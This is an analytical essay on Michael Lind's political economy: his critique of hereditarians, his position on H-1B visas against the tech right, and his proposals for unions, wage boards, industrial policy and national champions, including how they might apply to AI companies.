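Lind's August 2023 essay, *Against the Eugenicons*, is about people who hold that class and race hierarchies reflect inborn ability. He names many of them, including Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein, who wrote *The Bell Curve* (1994), the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, the economist Gregory Clark and the writers Steve Sailer, Jason Richwine, Bo Winegard and Razib Khan. He spends the most time on Richard Hanania, a political commentator whom HuffPost had just exposed as the pseudonymous author of racist articles. Hanania apologised and said he had outgrown those views, but Lind doubts it because Hanania had made similar arguments under his own name only months before the exposure.

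Richwine had argued for admitting fewer Hispanic immigrants because of their average IQ. Lind's main scientific objection is that "Hispanic" covers both a Mayan from Yucatán and an Argentine whose ancestors were all Italian, so the group's average is little evidence about anyone's genes. American eugenicists of the 1920s used different categories and divided Europeans into three races.

Lind also thinks culture and economics explain more than genes do. After factories closed in the Midwest, death rates rose among middle-aged white Americans while they fell among black and Hispanic Americans. Genes cannot have changed that quickly. This is good evidence that circumstances can ruin a community, although a hereditarian could still say that some other, more stable difference is genetic. Lind is less careful when he calls it "startling" that conscientiousness could be highly heritable. Twin studies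 commonly find that personality is partly heritable, but this finding is about differences between individuals and does not show that one race or class is superior to another.

The essay is most useful on politics, where Lind argues that hereditarian and libertarian ideas support each other. A libertarian explaining why markets leave so much wealth in a few hands can say that the rich have better genes. A hereditarian who fears the majority will want to move decisions from government to markets, where influence depends on money rather than numbers. Lind says telling "right-wing donors and tech bros" they are genetically superior is a good way to get grants. He guesses that many hereditarians work in Silicon Valley, but he offers no figures and accuses no founder.

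Hanania links this essay to the later alliance. According to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), he seems to have coined the term "tech right" in a 2023 post that welcomed the rightward turn of Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and the investor David Sacks.

### The H-1B dispute

Lind has discussed Musk more directly in an interview with spiked, a British online magazine. According to the magazine's summary, he explores tensions in Trump's movement between "pro-worker populism and Elon Musk's libertarianism". The wording is the magazine's, so it is weak evidence of how Lind would describe Musk's beliefs. A quarrel over visas in December 2024 is an example of this kind of conflict.

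The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign graduate for a skilled job, nominally for up to six years. The main quota is 85,000 new visas a year. Norman Matloff, a retired computer scientist, explains in Compact's *No, There Aren’t Good H-1B Visas* how these workers come to depend on one firm. Most want a green card, which gives permanent residence and usually requires the employer's sponsorship. A worker who changes firms must start the process again, and a promotion would count as a new job. Indians can wait decades because each country has a limit on green cards. Matloff cites a study that compared workers' pay before and after they received green cards and estimated that being tied to an employer lowered it by about 25 per cent. At that rate, a programmer who could earn $120,000 on the open market would get $90,000.

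The quarrel began when Musk asked for ideas about wasteful spending. Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist whom Trump had chosen as an AI adviser, suggested more skilled immigration. Joe Lonsdale, another investor, said America needed the best people to build the best companies. Musk added that the number of possible jobs is practically infinite, so immigrants need not take work from Americans.

The two sides' proposals overlap, and Oren Cass of American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to favour workers, thought the sides differed less on policy than in their regard for American workers. The founders promised higher living standards, generous public services and a strong military, but said little about jobs for Americans. If jobs are infinite, Cass asked, why not create some that Americans could fill?

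| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Vivek Ramaswamy, then co-head of DOGE | Replace the lottery for visas with selection on merit, end service tied to one company, and admit the best people faster |
| American Compass | Give visas only to the highest-paid jobs, and phase them down |
| Matloff | Rank applications by salary, and issue green cards as soon as the government approves them |
| Lind | Abolish all temporary work visas, so that every foreign worker is a permanent resident |

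Lind has held this view since at least Barack Obama's presidency, when he attacked a Senate plan for more guest workers in *Immigration, yes. Indentured serfdom, no* but called its increase in skilled immigration reasonable. He left the total number of immigrants open to debate and insisted only that they all have the same workplace rights as citizens. Lind (2026) repeated the argument in a July UnHerd column about a Republican bill on farm labour, where he called abolishing guest-worker visas the test of whether a politician is really on workers' side.

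His complaint is therefore mostly about the tie to the employer, which Ramaswamy also wanted to end. Matloff also thinks foreign graduates at leading firms harm American engineers more than cheap outsourced staff do, because the graduates compete for better jobs. Lind's plan would let them bargain for full pay, but it would not end that competition.

Lind also exaggerates when he calls H-1B workers indentured servants, whom he defines as people who may not quit without their employer's permission. H-1B workers may resign, and federal rules generally give them up to 60 days to find another firm to sponsor them. But the lost pay shows that many cannot bargain freely.

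Lind accuses libertarians of hypocrisy for supporting visas that tie foreign workers to their employers, and says that the libertarian philosophers Murray Rothbard and Robert Nozick would have let people sell themselves into slavery. But in 2013 he listed open borders among the features of a libertarian country, and a libertarian who believed in open borders would let foreign workers change jobs whenever they liked. The charge fits employers who want to keep workers from leaving better than it fits libertarian theory.

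Lind's economic argument is also stronger for farms than for software, which is the best point in Lonsdale's favor. When pickers' wages are low, a farmer has less reason to buy machinery, but an engineer at a technology company may be designing such machinery.

Progressive Hub's *We Can’t Assume That Trump Will Author His Own Undoing* reports that Musk's side won and the visa programme survived, though Ramaswamy lost his post partly because of his remarks about lazy American workers. The victory was incomplete, because in September 2025 Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B petitions.

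### Musk and the state

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff, who published *Muskism* in 2026, think "libertarian" is the wrong word for Musk. In New Lines Magazine's *How Elon Musk Fuses Rockets and Tech to Shape Modern Society*, Slobodian calls the concept a "red herring". Chicago Booth's *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism* discusses a definition of Muskism as the belief that founder-controlled firms should lead civilisation, with democratic institutions in a supporting role. One of the hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, summed up the result as dependence on Musk instead of the state. In *Prof. Slobodian*, an interview with Gultasli, Slobodian describes a "state symbiosis" in which technology firms and governments rely on each other.

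Slobodian and Tarnoff are right by Lind's own 2013 definition. Musk, whose rocket company depends partly on government contracts, does not want minimal government. They can also explain why he would want to run part of the government himself, whereas a libertarian might be content to shrink it.

Musk's argument about infinite jobs was still the usual free-market case against protecting workers. He can want a state that spends heavily as his customer but regulates employment weakly, and the weak regulation is what mainly affects a programmer waiting for a green card. The objection therefore shows that "libertarian" is the wrong label for Musk, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over workers. It also suggests that Lind's essay on Caesarism, in which he fears that officials and businessmen will govern through one man, is a better guide to Musk than his essays on libertarianism.

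### Shared aims, and the alliance in 2026

Many commentators thought the founders had made a mistake by allying with the populists. According to the magazine The Argument, the economist Noah Smith and others held that the Democrats had driven away a socially liberal but free-market industry, which then joined a movement that had never believed in free markets. The Argument objects that this view wrongly treats the tech right and populism as opposed.

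Some evidence supports the objection. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* recounts that Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, argued in a February 2025 talk for what she called a "Tech–Family Alliance". The following month, Vice President J. D. Vance told technology investors at the American Dynamism Summit that cheap labour is a crutch that holds back innovation. He argued that workers and inventors would both gain if companies had to use better machines.

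Lind says much the same about farms and wants the government to subsidise machinery for them, so Vance's argument is hard for him to reject. He could reply that higher productivity does not raise wages by itself, because firms may keep the gains unless workers have the power to demand a share, and support for new machines does not give workers that power.

The populists Lind has in mind want higher wages. Others care more about national or racial identity, and Slobodian sees Musk's companies and the far right growing closer on those issues. "You can't just take the rockets and leave the far-right identitarianism," he told New Lines. If identity holds the alliance together, a dispute over pay may not break it, and Lind's essay on hereditarianism would describe the allies' shared belief better than his economics does.

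The economist Rodrik (2025), by contrast, predicted that economic nationalists and the "techno-right" would come into open conflict and that Trump's coalition would implode. Musk did clash with members of Trump's cabinet in March 2025 and later fell out with Trump himself, and a New Atlantis headline dated the alliance "2025–2025". But Mead, in *The Rise of the Tech Hamiltonians*, describes a feud that Trump was still trying to contain. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, wants to drive out the billionaires who, he believes, have made American workers something like indentured servants and serfs. Mead writes that Trump seems rather fond of these billionaires. After photographs of Bannon with Jeffrey Epstein came out in December 2025, Musk posted that Bannon would soon be back in prison.

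Talking Points Memo saw signs that Republicans would turn voters against the technology billionaires in 2026 over electricity prices and jobs lost to AI. But Lind was angry with farm employers that summer. In July he attacked a guest-worker bill backed by more than 400 farming groups, and he complained that every Republican president of the past generation, including Trump, had favoured more such workers. If he is right, the party was siding with employers against workers long before the technology founders joined it.

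## Democratic and national control of technology

Lind expects business interests to control both American parties except on rare occasions, so he does not rely on politicians to restrain large firms unprompted. He favours a democratic pluralism in which unions, local communities and congregations are strong enough to bargain with the elite. He also favours an economic nationalism in which a strong state works with large firms to build the industries the country needs for prosperity and defence. The two may conflict, because a state that relies on a few firms can end up serving them.

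### Unions, wards and congregations

In *Democratic Pluralism for the 21st Century* (Compact, October 2022), Lind argues that modern industrial societies have only three basic models to choose from. Liberals, among whom he counts libertarians, want order to emerge from voluntary dealings between individuals and trust competition to break up concentrated power. Technocrats accept concentrated power as long as experts hold it. Pluralists care more about who has authority over what. They want government to run defence, law enforcement and public markets, and to let families, religions and industries largely govern themselves.

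Lind thinks competition cannot control technology companies. Large manufacturers have lower costs than small ones, and a social network becomes more useful as more people join, so a few firms will dominate whatever the antitrust authorities do. Organised money and bureaucracies run such a society, and ordinary people can check them only through what he calls "organized numbers". *The New Class War* names the guild, the ward and the congregation as three forms of organisation.

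*Hell to Pay* makes the case for the guild. Lind argues that a wage depends on bargaining power as well as a worker's skills. Suppose a warehouse worker adds $30 an hour to a company's income but cannot afford to refuse any offer above $15. Both sides gain from any wage in between, and the company can usually hold out longer. In a review for Commonweal, the labour historian Joseph McCartin lists the methods that Lind says keep pay near the lower figure. Employers tacitly share pay scales and agree not to hire each other's staff. Non-compete clauses bind an estimated 18 per cent of workers, and more than half of non-union workers in the private sector have had to give up the right to sue their employer. Companies also hire "gig" workers as independent contractors, who get no benefits.

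*Wage Rage*, a free-market review of the book in The Dispatch, replies that American wages have grown significantly and that private-sector unions have shrunk throughout the West. The wider decline of unions is a fair objection to blaming American employers alone. But wage growth doesn't refute Lind, because wages can rise and still be lower than they would have been if workers had more power.

Lind disagrees with Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labour secretary, who said she would rather pass a law than organise a union. In Persuasion's *Bring Back Countervailing Power* (2023), he argues that if friendly politicians could defeat the employers' lobbies, they would have raised wages already. But American law makes organising slow. Unless the employer agrees to a wider arrangement, a union must win over one Starbucks café or Amazon warehouse at a time. Only about 6 per cent of private-sector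 workers belong to unions. According to PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, campaigns at Starbucks, Amazon and Trader Joe's led to hundreds of union elections but almost no contracts.

Many other democracies have sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers negotiate for a whole industry. In *Hell to Pay*, Lind proposes bringing it to the United States by extending the Railway Labor Act of 1926, which covers railways and airlines. McCartin doubts this would work. The act did not produce sectoral bargaining in the airlines. Railway unions do have it, but the act makes striking almost impossible for them, so they have little leverage.

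Lind thinks Congress is unlikely to require sectoral bargaining, and in the Persuasion essay he prefers wage boards. A governor or mayor appoints representatives of workers and employers, and sometimes of consumers or government, to a board that recommends minimum pay, hours and benefits for a low-wage occupation. States and cities can set up boards without a new federal law. Employers in these occupations also cannot easily avoid the standards by moving work abroad, because jobs such as office cleaning must be done on site.

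In *Can Wage Boards Work in America*, Rosado Marzan says reviving wage boards will be difficult, though he sees some chance of success in Seattle and California. His LPE Project essay notes that some advocates described New York's fast-food board as sectoral bargaining, but in his view it involved no effective bargaining. A board needs a sympathetic governor or mayor to appoint it, so Lind's position is closer to Perkins's than he thinks.

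Wage boards could raise pay in Amazon's warehouses, but they would have no say over what YouTube recommends or what Palantir builds. Technology companies also need fewer workers than the old industrial firms did. Kabaservice (2026) notes in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment* that Ford employed about three in every 2,000 Americans in 1925, whereas the core staff of a technology company is a small group of highly educated professionals. Lind doubts that machines will soon replace workers on a mass scale, and his plan depends on his being right, because easily replaced workers have little bargaining power.

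Employees have occasionally restrained technology companies. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) recalls that Google chose not to renew a Defense Department contract in 2018 after an uproar among its staff, but pursued similar contracts once the uproar had died down. Google's engineers belong to the overclass under Lind's definition, so this temporary check on the company came from the class whose power he wants to check.

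Lind says least about how to rebuild the ward. The old party machines gave neighbourhoods some power because a local boss who could deliver votes could ask for jobs and services in return. Lind wants mass-membership parties again but admits that American parties have disintegrated as organisations. Residents can nevertheless block some of the data centres that AI companies need, which gives residents power over where a company builds but not over what it does with its computers. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

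Lind's model for the congregation is the Catholic Legion of Decency, which pressed Hollywood and comic-book publishers to censor themselves in the mid-twentieth century. He calls himself a "heathen", but he thinks organised religion may be the last mass-membership institution in America that can resist the overclass.

The Legion fits badly with some of Lind's other arguments. He says each institution should govern its own sphere, but the Legion affected what people of every faith could see at the cinema. He also objects when a bank or bookseller shuts people out for their opinions, and a director whose film the Legion condemned might have seen little difference. Lind could reply that the Legion had ordinary churchgoers behind it, while a handful of executives run a platform. That would make the Legion's pressure more democratic, but it would not protect anyone who disagreed with the churchgoers.

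Lind writes that just rebuilding collective bargaining "will take decades or generations, if it happens at all". In the meantime, founders will keep most of their present freedom unless the state acts.

### Hamilton's state

Lind takes his economic nationalism from Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, who wanted the government to protect and support new industries. Mere Orthodoxy quotes Lind's view that if Americans had listened to Adam Smith, the United States would never have become an industrial economy. Hamiltonians accept big industry and want a national government strong enough to control it. Lind judges economic policy by whether it tends to "raise or depress the incomes of most Americans" in the long run, regardless of how it affects American corporations.

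He applies the tradition to competition with China. He published the essay *Winning the Second Cold War* in Compact in November 2023, and in American Compass' *So What If Tariffs Are Taxes* he defends tariffs as an answer to China's subsidised electric cars. His most detailed plan is in an essay on "industrial security" for American Compass, where he complains that no other great power has let private companies dismantle its defence industries for short-term profit. America invented the microchip but depends on Taiwan and other countries for its supply, and one Chinese company, DJI, makes more than 70 per cent of the world's civilian drones.

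Lind would have the Defense Department sort critical supply chains into three schedules. Only American-owned suppliers in the continental United States could provide goods on Schedule A. Schedule B would also admit firms from military allies, and Schedule C would add firms from nonaligned countries. The Small Business Administration would give critical companies loans and grants and, where necessary, buy shares in them, and the president could waive the agency's limits on company size. Taiwan would be hard to place, since it makes the chips that America most needs but has no mutual defence treaty with the United States.

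Lind also wants the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a federal body that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, to review American companies' investments abroad. In his example, CFIUS could forbid a chipmaker to close the last semiconductor factory in America while it builds new ones overseas. This would limit the arbitrage that he blames for the decline of workers' power, at least in industries that matter for defence, because companies that cannot threaten to leave have to bargain with their existing workers.

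But economic nationalism does not have to put workers first. ITIF's *National Developmentalism* (2019) summarises an American Affairs article in which Lind and Robert Atkinson, his co-author on *Big Is Beautiful*, argued that the state's key role is to foster industrial and economic development. They wanted trade and immigration policy to make the American economy as competitive as possible. ITIF's *National Developmentalism* (2024) put neither consumers' nor workers' welfare first, on the theory that both will rise if national economic welfare does. Lind's own test of typical incomes is stricter. If a subsidised chipmaker won back the world market but paid its staff no more than before, ITIF could count that as a success, while Lind would have to ask who received the gains.

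### National champions

A national champion is a company that the state supports because it wants a strong domestic firm in an important industry. ITIF's *What Kind of Industrial Policy* (2023) argues that government should embrace large corporations while making sure they pursue goals aligned with the state's. A government with only one capable supplier of rockets or chips will find it difficult to secure that alignment, because the supplier knows the government cannot buy elsewhere.

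Since 2025 the U.S. government has taken several steps that resemble Lind's plan. It took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto any move of production abroad. CFR describes the government as acting like an activist investor, with small stakes but much influence over how companies use their capital. So far the government seems to put at least as much pressure on companies as they put on it.

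The trade in AI chips is a more worrying case. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* says the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 on national security grounds. By August it had allowed them again, on condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD hand over part of the revenue. The government then had a financial interest in sales it had called dangerous. The AI Now Institute lists other ties between the government and the industry, including direct investment in AI companies, help with selling their products abroad and a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. The institute wants the government to rule out a bailout of the industry, but each new investment makes such a promise harder to believe.

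The danger extends to defence, Lind's main reason for wanting champions. Sitaraman (2026), in *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy*, argues that concentrated wealth corrupts a country's dealings abroad and so threatens national security. On the left, Jacobin's *The Return of Industrial Policy* (2026) introduces a lecture by the sociologist Vivek Chibber with the warning that state intervention won't necessarily help workers, especially if business is in charge.

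Lind comes closest to addressing capture in *Hell to Pay*, where he proposes a "tripartite government-industry-labor partnership". Reading the proposal this way is an inference, because he does not present it as a remedy for capture. A union inside a subsidised company would know if managers were preparing to move production abroad and would have good reason to object, so the government would hear from someone other than the company's owners.

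The Dispatch argues that such partnerships make capture worse. It says established firms use their official position against start-ups and consumers, unions use theirs against the unemployed, and companies succeed through political influence more than innovation. It calls the system corporatism, "a name that he does not use", though Lind did use it in his Compact essay. There he distinguished the compulsory bodies that Mussolini's dictatorship controlled from bargaining between organised business and labour in democracies such as Germany and Sweden.

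That answers the charge of authoritarianism but not of cronyism. An essay published by American Compass, where Lind also writes, claims only that corporatist countries continuously manage capture, not that they eliminate it. This seems right, because a union would resist a champion that cut wages or moved jobs abroad but might help it keep out competitors or obtain another subsidy, since the union's members would share the proceeds. Lind needs some other protection for customers and rivals. His common-carrier rules would provide part of it, but he has ruled out breaking up the champions.

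The two kinds of control conflict directly over data centres. A government that considers AI vital to defence will want them built quickly, while the residents of a county may not want them at all. Another American Compass writer, replying to Lind, argued that strong national institutions often help local communities to thrive, but that does not help when the government and a community want opposite things. Lind's pluralism leaves defence to the central government, so the county would lose whenever officials could describe a data centre as a defence project. Lind says politics should begin by identifying which authority has jurisdiction, but he does not say who should decide when two authorities both claim it. A national champion would be well placed to advise the government on who has jurisdiction.

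### Karp's technological republic

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, also wants technology companies to serve the nation. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley has devoted its talent to consumer apps, and they argue that it should return to the spirit of the Cold War, when engineers saw national projects as part of their work. Karp followed the book in April 2026 with a manifesto in which, according to Kabaservice, he asks technology leaders to take an active role in national security, give the public economic growth and security, and defend Western culture.

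Lind would agree with much of this, since he also admires the industrial state of the mid-twentieth century and thinks companies have neglected the nation's needs. But Karp calls for a "union of the state and the software industry", a phrase that doesn't mention organised labour. Palantir would be both a partner in this arrangement and one of its suppliers.

Liberties objects that the industry never stopped working for the government. The large technology firms hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts, and Karp has exaggerated their reluctance to make his own company look unusually patriotic. The article also argues that Palantir, like any public company, must put its shareholders' profits first. That is less convincing, because Palantir's founders have enough shareholder votes that they could probably accept lower profits. The public would still depend on how the founders,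 whom voters cannot remove, understand the national interest.

Kabaservice thinks a governing elite can learn responsibility. The writer Tanner Greer had told the technology elite to study the industrialists and politicians who led America between 1860 and 1930. Kabaservice prefers their successors of 1940 to 1970, who in his view put the nation above their class and welcomed talented outsiders. Lind admires almost the same decades but explains them differently. He writes in Persuasion that relying on "benevolent elites" is "no substitute for worker power". Kabaservice's own history supports Lind, because he says the Depression and the Second World War chastened the later elite. The technology elite has suffered neither, so an appeal like Karp's is unlikely to have the same effect on it.

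### AI companies

Lind does not appear to have said anything in 2025 or 2026 about who should control AI companies. He became economics editor of Commonplace, American Compass's magazine, and his UnHerd columns from early 2025 covered subjects such as equality, nationhood and Trump's foreign policy. During Trump's second term, he discussed industrial policy with Teixeira in the podcast *Trump, Tariffs, and the Future of Industrial Policy*. By Teixeira's account, Lind approved of some of the tariffs and of a partial separation from China's economy but thought much of what the administration did was too haphazard.

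The requirements his scheme would place on an AI company are therefore an inference. The company would have to buy critical chips from approved suppliers, get federal permission before moving strategic work abroad, and serve its customers on equal terms. It would also have to bargain with organised workers. Its own engineers mostly belong to the overclass, so the workers represented ought to be those whose jobs its systems change, such as call-centre staff. But unions bargain with their members' own employers, and wage boards set terms for a single occupation. Lind would need a new kind of body to give call-centre workers a say over a product that another company makes.
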